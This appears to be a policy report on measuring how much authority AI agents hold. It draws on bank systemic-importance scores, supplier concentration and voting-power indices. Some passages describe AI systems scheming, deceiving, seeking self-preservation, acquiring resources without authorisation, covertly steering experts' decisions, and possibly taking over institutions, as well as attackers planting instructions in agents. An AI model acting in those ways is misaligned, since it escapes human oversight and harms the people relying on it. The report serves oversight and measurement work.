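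None of these five scores combines all four components of authority. The score from Narayanan and Nagaraj comes closest, since it covers breadth and supervision, and grades reversibility on two levels. It reflects resources only through a ten-point judgement of possible harm, and does not measure how often an agent acts. A company could record each agent's spending limit and number of unsupervised actions per day, but adding them to the formula would require new weights.

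| Score | What it measures | Breadth of access | Resources | Reversibility | Unsupervised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS | Severity of one flaw in an agent | Three grades for tools, and partly through the base | No | No | Whether the agent acts alone, not how often |
| Recursive Governance | Possible harm from an agent | Weighted number of tools, up to a limit | Only through the impact grade | Reversible or irreversible, for tools that make changes | Five grades of oversight, but no rate |
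| Agency-Risk Index | Sophistication and independence | No | No | No | One criterion out of 12, with no rate |
| AAI-Index | Capability in tests | Kinds of tool the agent uses successfully in tests | No | No | Uninterrupted actions in tests |
| Authority scope | Granted authority | Every permitted action | Only if the assessor includes them in impact | Only if the assessor includes it in impact | No |

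## How other critical dependencies are scored

Financial regulators have published a list of the world's most important banks since 2011, and a bank's score helps determine how much capital it must hold. No score for AI agents has a comparable record. The bank score measures dependence rather than authority, but it offers rare evidence of what happens to a composite index once it has financial consequences.

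### Dependence and authority

Dependence is the harm that would follow if a system stopped working, and authority is what the system can do while it runs. Suppose a bank's branches rely on a translation model to read documents from foreign customers. The model has no tools and therefore no authority, but if it stops, the branches can't open accounts for those customers until they find translators. A trading agent that manages a company's cash reserve has a lot of authority, even though the company depends on it little. It can place 2,000 orders a day with up to $1 million, but if it stops, the cash sits in a bank account and earns a little less.

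Some systems hold authority and are also hard to replace, such as a refund agent at a firm that no longer employs enough clerks to take over the agent's work. This dependence makes the agent's authority harder to revoke. But neither score can replace the other, because the translation model would rank above the trading agent on dependence and below it on authority.

### The Basel Committee's score

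In *Global systemically important banks*, the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, sets out a method for scoring banks by how much damage their failure would do to the world's financial system, not how likely they are to fail. The dollars-a-day figure for AI agents likewise leaves out the error rate.

The Committee collects data from a sample made up mainly of the 75 largest banks. It uses 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20 per cent of the score. For each indicator, it calculates the bank's share of the total for the whole sample:

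Indicator score = (bank's amount / sample total) × 10,000

A bank with 1 per cent of the total scores 100. The indicators within a category count equally, except in substitutability, where assets held for clients and payments each count twice as much as underwriting and trading volume. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number.

This example scores an invented bank using sample totals from the Basel Committee's data page, *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. At the end of 2024, the banks in the sample had total exposures (loans, investments and other commitments) of €112,282 billion. The invented bank has €2,246 billion of this, or 2 per cent, so it scores 200 for size. For simplicity, it has the same share of every indicator within a category.

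| Category | What the indicators measure | Bank's share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2% | 200 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities in other countries | 1.5% | 150 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | 1.5% | 150 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting and trading volume | 10% | 1,000, capped at 500 |
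| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale | 1.5% | 150 |

The overall score is (200 + 150 + 150 + 500 + 150)/5 = 230. Banks that score 130 or more go on the list, in one of five buckets. Banks in each bucket must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The requirement is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

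| Bucket | Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

The invented bank only just reaches bucket 2. The real list of November 2026 has 29 banks, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, and bucket 5 is empty. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket, raising its extra requirement to 2 per cent, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down one, lowering its requirement to 1 per cent (Walker, 2026, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*).

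Without the cap on substitutability, the invented bank would score 330 and enter bucket 3. The Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that this category affected banks that dominate payments, underwriting or the safekeeping of assets more than it had intended. With the cap, the invented bank could double its share of these services to 20 per cent without changing its score. Substitutability comes closest of the categories to measuring dependence, but the cap keeps it from measuring further increases where dependence is greatest. The Committee's rules commit it to looking for an alternative that would let it remove the cap.

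Market share is also only a rough guide to substitutability, which is how quickly and cheaply customers could replace what they depend on. The Committee reasons that customers would pay more to replace a bank with a large share of a service. That is probably true on average, but a bank with 10 per cent of the world's payments would be much easier to replace if its rivals had spare capacity and used the same message formats.

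### Shares of a moving total

Before the cap, the scores of all the banks in the sample add up to about 10,000, however large the banking system becomes. If every bank doubled in size, no score would change. A bank that stays the same size can fall in the ranking as others grow. The sample's total exposures grew from €66,313 billion at the end of 2013 to €112,282 billion at the end of 2024, so the size score of a bank with constant exposures of €2,246 billion would have fallen from 339 to 200.

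This suits the Committee's purpose, which is to compare banks, but relative scores can't track a trend in AI authority.

American regulators also apply a second method, which multiplies a bank's figures by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by current totals. A bank's score therefore rises even when the bank grows only in line with the economy. The Financial Services Forum, an industry group for large banks, complains in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026) that the Federal Reserve acknowledged this problem in 2015 but adopted no regular adjustment. The regulators' 2026 proposal would link the coefficients to economic growth each year. With its other changes, it would lower the average extra requirement from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). EconoTimes reports in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel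 III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* that the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rule on 1 December.

The argument for that adjustment, that a larger economy can support larger banks, doesn't carry over well to AI agents. An authority index measured in dollars should correct for inflation, but if agents' authority grows as fast as the economy or faster, readers need to see that growth.

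### Shrinking for the reporting date

Because the capital requirement rises in steps, a bank just above a step has a strong reason to shrink. Suppose the invented bank cuts its derivatives by a tenth on the last day of the year, when they are measured under the Committee's rules. Its complexity score falls from 150 to 145 and its overall score from 230 to 229, which puts it in bucket 1. If the bank has €600 billion of risk-weighted assets, it now needs €3 billion less capital. The cut amounts to about €1.1 trillion of derivatives in notional value, the sum from which the parties calculate their payments. The bank doesn't need that much money to close the contracts.

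Regulators call this window dressing. In *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) tested whether the score causes the year-end drop, using quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 large banks that accounted for 97 per cent of the world's privately traded derivatives. Activity often falls at the end of the year for other reasons, such as holidays and other rules that use year-end figures. To isolate the score's effect, they compared banks close to a bucket boundary with banks further away, before and after the capital requirements took effect in 2016.

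The two groups had behaved similarly before 2016. Afterwards, the banks near a boundary cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the total year-end fall, or some €30 trillion, to the score. This is around 5 per cent of global activity. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, their shorter account (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), gives a range of 3 to 5 per cent. The response is large given that derivatives determine only a fifteenth of a bank's score. There was weaker evidence of a similar response in repos, a form of short-term borrowing against securities.

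Window dressing also changes which banks face the requirements. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik found in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* that banks in the EU shrank enough at year-end to lower their extra capital requirements or stay off the list. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate from the same researchers that up to 13 banks had lower requirements as a result between 2014 and 2020, and that three avoided the list. When one bank shrinks, the sample total also falls, which raises the scores of banks whose size hasn't changed.

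Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told the Committee that the evidence of window dressing was not robust. IIF (2024) added that banks are unlikely to be able to manipulate a relative score, since the indicators correlate only weakly with the total. This argument is convincing for a bank in the middle of a bucket. If the invented bank scored 280, closing every derivative contract it had would lower its score by only 10 points, and it would need to lose 51 to drop a bucket. The argument is less convincing for a bank at the bottom of the bucket, with a score of 230, because Naylor and colleagues found window dressing among banks near a boundary.

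In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values, and asked whether banks should calculate them from daily, month-end or quarter-end figures. The IIF urged it to avoid daily and monthly averages. Basel Committee (2026) announced final amendments against window dressing on 16 October, together with a consultation on the whole method. The American proposal would also raise its requirement in increments of 0.1 percentage points, so a bank would gain much less from getting just below a boundary.

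Companies could lower an authority score for the reporting date more easily than banks can shrink their balance sheets, because an administrator can revoke an access token in a minute and issue it again the next morning. Suppose a payments agent has a limit of $10 million all year except on 31 December, when the company lowers it to $1 million. A score based on the year-end limit would use $1 million, while one based on the daily average would use $9.98 million.

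Averages don't work for every part of an authority index because, unlike a bank's size, an agent's full access can be abused in a single day. If an agent has a limit of $1 million for most of the year but $10 million for ten days, its average is about $1.25 million, yet a thief who took it over during those ten days could steal $10 million. The worst-case figure should therefore use the highest value in the period, and averages should be kept for measures of ordinary activity.

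### Technology suppliers to finance

Banks depend on software companies and cloud providers, and regulators have begun to identify the suppliers whose failure would affect many financial firms at once. The Basel Committee (2025) approved principles for managing these risks, but the principles don't rank suppliers. The EU and the UK have gone further by creating powers to designate individual suppliers as critical.

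The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives this power to the three European authorities that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets. They consider four criteria:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the financial firms that use it are
- how far those firms rely on it for critical or important functions
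- how hard it would be to replace, including the difficulty of moving data and workloads elsewhere

The authorities start with numerical tests, such as whether the supplier supports critical functions at 10 per cent or more of the firms in a category such as insurers. They get the data from registers in which financial firms must list their technology contracts. The authorities then assess the suppliers that pass this stage more broadly, which requires judgement on matters like the lack of real alternatives. A supplier may object before they decide.

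The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, IBM, Bloomberg and the data-centre operator Equinix. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, although the three large cloud companies on the list also sell access to AI models. A bank that uses a model through its cloud provider may therefore appear to depend only on the cloud provider, unless its register also lists the subcontractors.

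The UK leaves more to judgement. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier if it believes a failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are and how many and what kinds of firms use them, but the law sets no score or numerical cut-off. The detailed rules for designated suppliers took effect in January 2025, and a year later the Treasury had not designated any.

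Judgement lets the authorities act on facts that numbers don't capture, such as two suppliers sharing a data centre. But neither regime publishes a score for each supplier, so outsiders can't tell whether a company narrowly qualified or whether dependence on it has doubled since the previous list. The designations are useful for deciding whom to supervise but of little use for tracking dependence over time.

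### The open-source criticality score

Much of the world's software relies on free components that volunteers maintain. The criticality score, which the Google engineer Rob Pike devised and the Open Source Security Foundation publishes, estimates how important each project is from public data. It combines signals such as the number of contributors, the frequency of changes and the number of other projects that depend on this one:

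Score = [sum of wᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ)/log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))] / (sum of wᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the value of a signal, wᵢ is its weight and Tᵢ is the value at which the signal counts in full. For the number of dependent projects, the original version sets T at 500,000. A project with 5,000 dependents gets log(5,001)/log(500,001), or 0.65, for this signal. A project with 50,000 gets 0.82, and one with 500,000 or more gets 1.

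The logarithm keeps a few enormous projects from making all the others look negligible, which helps when choosing a few hundred projects to protect. It also hides differences among the largest projects, as logarithmic scores for money do with the largest sums.

Several signals measure how active a project is rather than how many people need it. In 2024 developers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool present in many Linux systems. Someone had planted it after winning the trust of the project's one main volunteer maintainer. A project with few contributors, like XZ Utils, gets a lower criticality score, even though losing or corrupting it would do the same damage. An authority index that gave higher scores for activity would have the same fault.

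### Concentration and energy imports

Even a complete list of suppliers doesn't show how evenly a buyer's dependence is spread among them. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. If a country gets 60 per cent of its imported gas from one supplier and 20 per cent from each of two others, the index is:

60² + 20² + 20² = 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400

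The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so its maximum is 10,000, for a single supplier. Squaring gives large suppliers disproportionate weight. A supplier with 60 per cent of the market can contribute 82 per cent of the index.

The figure of 4,400 would be the same whether imported gas provided 5 per cent of the country's energy or 90 per cent. It would also be the same whether the country could switch suppliers in a week by ordering tankers or needed five years to build a pipeline. A concentration index therefore has to be used with measures of scale and substitutability.

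The shares can also mislead if suppliers have a common source. If the two smaller suppliers only resell gas from the largest, the country has one supplier and the index should be 10,000. Similarly, a company might buy agents from three vendors and believe it has spread its risk, even though all three run on the same model. The company would then depend on that model's developer, and an outage there would stop every agent. A flaw that let an attacker steer the model could also give the attacker the authority of every agent at once.

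### Dependence on AI suppliers

Financial authorities have begun to apply these ideas to AI. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across countries and publishes the list of important banks, released a report on monitoring the use of AI in finance. In it, the FSB treats reliance on a few AI suppliers as one of the main weaknesses to watch. It also discusses indicators of how critical the services are, how concentrated their supply is and how easily firms could replace them. The FSB found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring and lacked comparable data.

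In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common model providers made up 44 per cent of all model providers named, and the three most common cloud providers made up 73 per cent of all cloud providers named. These percentages are based on counts of mentions, so a provider that drafts emails for one bank adds as much as a provider that runs another bank's fraud checks. They measure concentration but are little help in estimating how much harm an outage would do.

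In the same survey, firms reported that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent involved fully autonomous decisions. British finance could therefore have depended substantially on AI suppliers while granting AI systems little independent authority. Both figures are two years old and have probably changed, but regulators could repeat the questions about supplier dependence and decision-making together.

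### What an index of authority can borrow

The bank score's most useful feature is that the Committee publishes its sample totals along with the banks' figures, so anyone can see how large one bank is relative to the others and how fast the whole sample is growing. A regulator could do the same for authority by adding up the amounts that agents can commit at every reporting company. The totals would show the trend, and each company's share would show where authority was concentrated.

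This would require companies to report in a common format. The Basel rules require banks with exposures above €200 billion to disclose their indicators, even if they are outside the main sample. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, describes a possible increase in the threshold to €350 billion, which would reduce the number of banks reporting from outside the main sample by 60 per cent. This would barely affect scores, because those banks don't contribute to the sample totals. For AI agents, a cut-off based on company size would be riskier, since a small payment processor may let its agents move more money than a large manufacturer does.

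The Committee also scores each banking group as a whole, so a bank can't stay off the list by splitting into subsidiaries. Without a similar rule for AI agents, a company could replace one agent with a $1 million limit with ten agents limited to $100,000 each, all below the threshold for review.

Published thresholds let companies predict their duties. The evidence on window dressing supports raising those duties in small steps, but it doesn't justify keeping the thresholds secret. Supervisors' limited room for judgement is also worth copying. They can add a bank that scores below 130, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence about the impact of its failure. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its requirement than to raise it, while other countries' authorities need a stronger case to raise it. The rules for an authority index could likewise require more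 evidence from a company that wants its own agent's score reduced.

The authority score should exclude substitutability, because an agent that would take five months to replace can do no more damage while it runs than an identical agent with a replacement ready. Reporting the two measures together would still help, because in an emergency an owner may hesitate to switch off an agent that has high authority and no substitute.

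The cap, the reliance on market shares and the annual timetable are less suitable for an AI index. FSB (2025) used data from the end of 2024 for a list it published in November 2025. An eleven-month delay is tolerable for banks, whose size usually changes slowly, but an administrator can quickly give an agent access to a company's main account by changing one setting.

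## From single agents to a total tracked over time

A board or regulator tracking AI authority over time needs a combined figure for many agents. A company can add up the dollars its agents put at stake on an ordinary day, because each payment or code change happens once. Summing worst-case figures usually doesn't work, because several agents may draw on the same money or act through one another.

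### Adding up worst cases

Suppose three purchasing agents pay from one account that holds $1 million, and each can spend $500,000 before anyone can step in. Their worst-case losses add up to $1.5 million, but the account can lose only $1 million. If the company retires one of the agents, the sum falls by a third, but the most the account can lose stays the same.

Agents that pass on their permissions can cause a similar error. Suppose a coordinating agent has a payment card with a $50,000 limit and gives the card details to four helper agents. An assessor who scores the five agents separately and adds their limits gets $250,000. If the bank applies the limit to the card, the group can spend only $50,000. But if the company's own software applies the limit to each agent, the group can spend $250,000, and the coordinator has created $200,000 of new authority without any administrator raising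 a limit. Delegation can also distort the daily figure. If the coordinator's log records an instruction to pay and the helper's log records the payment, 100 payments appear as 200 actions, so an assessor should count only the payments.

Adding up agents' separate scores can also give too low a total. For example, one agent might be able to prepare payments to suppliers and another to approve them, up to $5 million. Neither can pay anyone alone, so an assessor who scores them separately gives both a zero. But an attacker whose planted instructions reached both agents could take the full $5 million.

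Agents that run on the same model can also fail together. Suppose 100 companies each run an agent that could lose $100,000, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If the failures are independent, the companies together lose $100,000 a year on average, and the chance of six or more failures in one year is less than 1 in 1,000. If all the agents run on one model and fail only through a flaw they share, the average loss is the same, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $10 million at once. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a few companies and models are likely to dominate at first, so a few systems would in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make.

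| Arrangement | Sum of separate figures | Worst case for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Three agents share a $1 million account | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Five agents share a card with a $50,000 limit | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| One agent prepares payments, another approves them | $0 | $5 million |
| 100 agents with separate accounts run on one model | $10 million | $10 million, possibly from one flaw |

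An assessor can avoid the first three errors by scoring connected agents as one agent. The group's reach is everything its members can reach, alone or together, and each limit applies wherever the software enforces it. For shared models, the assessor can report the largest amount that depends on any one model alongside the total. In the last example that amount is $10 million, but it would be $1 million if the companies divided their agents equally among ten unrelated models.

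### Shares, weights and a changing mix

Even a correct total can give a misleading picture of change. Suppose agents take 1 million actions in one year and 0.8 per cent are irreversible, the share Anthropic found in its usage records. The next year they take 10 million, and the share halves to 0.4 per cent. A report on shares would show a large improvement, although the number of irreversible actions has risen from 8,000 to 40,000. Yet the money at stake could still fall. If the average irreversible action could lose $100 in the first year and $10 in the second, the total potential loss drops from $800,000 to $400,000.

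Price indices, which track the cost of a basket of goods, have long had a similar problem. If the basket never changes, it eventually includes things people no longer buy. If this year's basket differs from last year's, the comparison mixes changes in price with changes in what people buy. In an authority index, the values assigned to each kind of action correspond to the basket. In the example below, a company's agents make many more code changes in the second year, but better backups have reduced the permanent loss that each change could cause.

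| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Possible permanent loss per code change | $10 | $2 |
| Payments | 100 | 150 |
| Possible permanent loss per payment | $100 | $100 |

With the first year's values applied to both years, the total rises from $20,000 to $115,000, or 5.75 times. With the second year's values, it rises from $12,000 to $35,000, or about 2.9 times. If each year keeps its own values, it rises from $20,000 to $35,000, or 1.75 times. Fixed values show how much more the agents are doing, while changing values also reflect the better backups. Both are useful, but a publisher who could choose between them each year could pick the growth rate it preferred.

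Fixed weights go out of date, and new kinds of action appear that had no weight in the first year. Statisticians handle this by calculating one year's score with both the old and new weights, then linking the two series. If a year scores 120 with the old weights and 90 with the new ones, and the following year scores 99 with the new ones, the index has grown by 10 per cent, so the linked figure is 132.

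A changing mix of users can hide a trend. Suppose novices leave 20 per cent of their agents' actions unsupervised and experts leave 40 per cent, and each group accounts for half of all actions. The overall share is 30 per cent. A year later the shares have risen to 25 and 45 per cent, but so many novices have joined that they account for 90 per cent of actions. The overall share has fallen to 27 per cent, even though both groups supervise less. Had the mix stayed the same, it would have risen to 35 per cent.

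A changing mix can also create an apparent trend. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, found that conversations that could disempower users became more common over time in user feedback data. The study does not establish why, but users choose whether to send feedback, so a change in who sends it could account for part of the rise.

### Who can decide an outcome

Some researchers would measure what people can still decide instead of what agents can do. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, 2026) takes this approach using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. The basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle an outcome if they agree, whatever everyone else prefers. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member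 would end this power.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement leaves fewer people in decision-making roles. AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive coalitions. Agenda control lets an AI system without a vote shape which options reach the people who vote.

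A bank's rules for approving a loan show what the metrics would record. At first, either of two officers can approve a loan. The bank then also requires an AI system's approval, later dismisses one officer, and finally lets the AI system decide alone.

| Who must approve | Minimal decisive coalitions for approval | AI system's Banzhaf share |
|---|---|---|
| Either officer | Officer 1; officer 2 | 0 |
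| The AI system and at least one of two officers | AI system and officer 1; AI system and officer 2 | 3/5 |
| The AI system and the remaining officer | AI system and officer | 1/2 |
| The AI system | AI system | 1 |

The smallest coalition has one member under both the first rule and the last, so we can use the coalitions' membership, but not size alone, to tell whether a bank is run by its officers or by software.

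The Banzhaf share in the last column is an older measure of voting power. It is based on how often each member is essential, meaning that a group able to approve a loan could not do so without that member. Under the second rule, three groups can approve a loan: the AI system with officer 1, the AI system with officer 2, and all three together. The AI system is essential in all three groups, officer 1 only in the first, and officer 2 only in the second. The AI system therefore holds three of the five essential places, and each officer holds one.

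Other versions of the calculation give different results. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) defines the Banzhaf index as the proportion of the other members' possible votes under which a member decides the outcome. The two officers can vote in four ways, and the AI system's vote matters in all of them except when both officers refuse, so its index is 3/4. The Shapley–Shubik index is instead based on every order in which the members could agree one after another, and is the proportion of those orders in which a member completes a successful group. For the AI system, it is 2/3. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) concludes that no single index suits every case.

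When the bank dismisses an officer, the AI system's Banzhaf share falls from 3/5 to 1/2, because the remaining officer can now block any loan. A report based on that share would show the AI system losing power just as a person lost their say. RAND's metrics would also show that the number of minimal coalitions had halved and only one person was still in any of them.

Power indices are also hard to calculate for large groups, because each additional member doubles the number of possible subgroups. Ten members can form about a thousand, and 40 can form about a trillion. In *InfluenceNet*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) describe this computation as a constraint for groups of ten or more, and they trained neural networks to estimate the answers. Most decisions in a company also have no written voting rule, so someone would have to work out who can really approve or block them.

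Moon and Boudreaux formally define the end state of the erosion of agency as one in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The bank's third rule doesn't create such a coalition even for loans, because either member can reject an application alone. The last rule creates one for loans, but the bank's people may still decide everything else. A human dictator with the final say on every question would also fit the definition, so the end state is a loss of human agency to AI only if the coalition consists of AI systems.

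RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) gives three reasons why people might not recover from that version of the end state: the AI systems would have to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be costly. RAND therefore recommends assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, much as an index could grade how easily a firm could revoke an agent's authority. It also suggests minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure.

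### Officers who follow the AI

A minimum level of human participation may achieve little if the people involved always accept the AI system's recommendation. The Banzhaf calculation treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so the AI system's share stays at 3/5 even if both officers always follow it and it therefore determines the outcome of every loan. RAND's coalitions also stay the same if an assessor derives them from the bank's written rules.

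Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. But a low override rate may only mean that the advice is good. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin avoided this problem in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent and make a policy recommendation. At four points in the analysis, the specialists had to choose between two defensible options, and without their knowledge, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. They chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The quality of the advice can't explain the difference, because the advice was chosen at random.

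The agent also favoured a randomly chosen final recommendation, but this had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Its leanings on the four earlier choices mattered more, and by themselves predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations. Only 15 per cent of the specialists mentioned the agent when they later explained their decisions, so an auditor who interviewed them would have underestimated its influence.

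The experts still had good reason to use AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, against 6 per cent with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Few managers would give up those gains to make their staff less reliant on AI.

If the two loan officers each followed the AI system 86 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both would refuse a loan it recommended in 2 per cent of cases (0.14 × 0.14). The other 98 per cent of the loans it recommended would be approved, compared with 75 per cent if the officers voted at random. Lending decisions may differ from statistical analysis, so a bank would need its own test. It could give officers borderline applications from past years with randomly assigned recommendations and measure how often the officers followed them.

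Sometimes an organisation's procedures encourage people to follow the AI. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, discusses how two US agencies, one for housing and one for consumer finance, used a tool called SweetREX. The agencies presumed the model's suggestions were correct, and staff had to justify any disagreement in writing. Staff kept the formal power to refuse, but agreeing took less work.

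Agenda control can be even harder to see in the rules. Suppose a program discards 900 of 1,000 loan applications and sends the rest to the officers. The rules may give it no vote, but nobody can get a loan without passing its filter, so it has as much power as an AI system whose approval is required. An assessor should include the program in the coalition even if the bank calls it a sorting tool.

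Copies of one model can have more power together than their separate votes suggest. If three AI systems and four people decide by majority with one vote each, every member has equal power, so the AI systems together have 43 per cent. But if the three run on one model and always vote alike, they act as a single member with three votes, and their Banzhaf share is 64 per cent. The same concern applies to people who use one model. In its report on Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, IT之家 mentions a warning that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus.

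### Measures for a whole society

RAND's work stems from the worry that people could lose influence through many small changes, none of which looks dangerous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes this argument and proposes measures that include the scale of unsupervised AI spending and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Unsupervised spending is close to the daily dollar figure for a single agent, and a regulator could add it up across companies. It leaves out unused authority and anything an agent can do without spending money. The share of major decisions is closer to RAND's approach, but it depends heavily on what counts as major. If AI systems make 5 of a company's 100 decisions worth over $1 million and 1,200 of its 2,000 decisions worth over $100,000, their share is 5 per cent at the higher threshold and 60 per cent at the lower one. Someone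 also has to decide who made a decision when a manager signed what an AI system had recommended.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues. These include distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and finding the point beyond which that influence is critically compromised. Neither measure does these things by itself. For example, a company's unsupervised spending might rise because agents have taken over reordering printer paper, which would leave its managers more time for important decisions. The paper calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and suggests that long-term studies might then detect it early.

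*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency at a given time with a single number, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). This number can't show how influence is distributed, since a society where everyone has half their former say might score 0.5, and so might one where half the population has none. The paper treats the chance of permanent loss separately because people may still be able to recover from a low score.

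The warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rank evidence of incidents. The institute, an American think tank, borrowed the method from intelligence agencies. It looks for seven kinds of behaviour:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

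| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No such behaviour in research, testing or use |
| 1 | Behaviour in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | Several incidents in use that show a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, several behaviours in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is on a large scale |

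The warning level can change without any change in authority. If researchers ran the first test for some behaviour and found it, the level could rise from 0 to 1 without any agent gaining access to anything. If companies gave their agents ten times as much money, the level would stay the same until something went wrong. The institute reports that all seven behaviours have appeared in deployed systems, so by its own definitions the level is at least 2, which leaves at most three steps to register any deterioration. The levels are more useful for deciding when to respond to bad behaviour. An authority total could complement them by showing how much the systems involved could affect.

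### Who holds the data

No single organisation has all the information needed to calculate an authority total. Companies that deploy agents know the agents' spending limits and access rights, and could calculate worst-case figures from them, but many lack complete logs of what the agents did. Banks and payment firms see the money move, but if an agent uses its owner's login, they may not be able to tell its payments from the owner's.

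Model providers have the largest records of use. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) drew on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and outsiders could not repeat that analysis without the company's help. A provider can see that a model has called a payment tool, but it often can't see how much money the account holds or whether someone at the customer approved the payment. It also has records only for its own models. Adding providers' records to their customers' logs would count many actions twice, so a regulator would need a way to match the two.

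Public data cover only some of the agents in use. Researchers such as Stein can count published tools and downloads, but not private tools, and a company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send usage records to anyone. Outsiders also depend on what AI companies choose to publish about their internal work, where agents may change the software that trains and monitors later models.

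Better coverage can look like a rise in authority. Suppose agents can commit a total of $200 million in each of two successive years. In the first year, companies accounting for half of that amount report, so the published total is $100 million. In the second, companies accounting for three-quarters report, so the total is $150 million. The apparent 50 per cent growth comes entirely from new reports. A regulator could calculate growth only from companies that reported in both years, but this would exclude companies that had just started using agents and so could miss much of the real growth.
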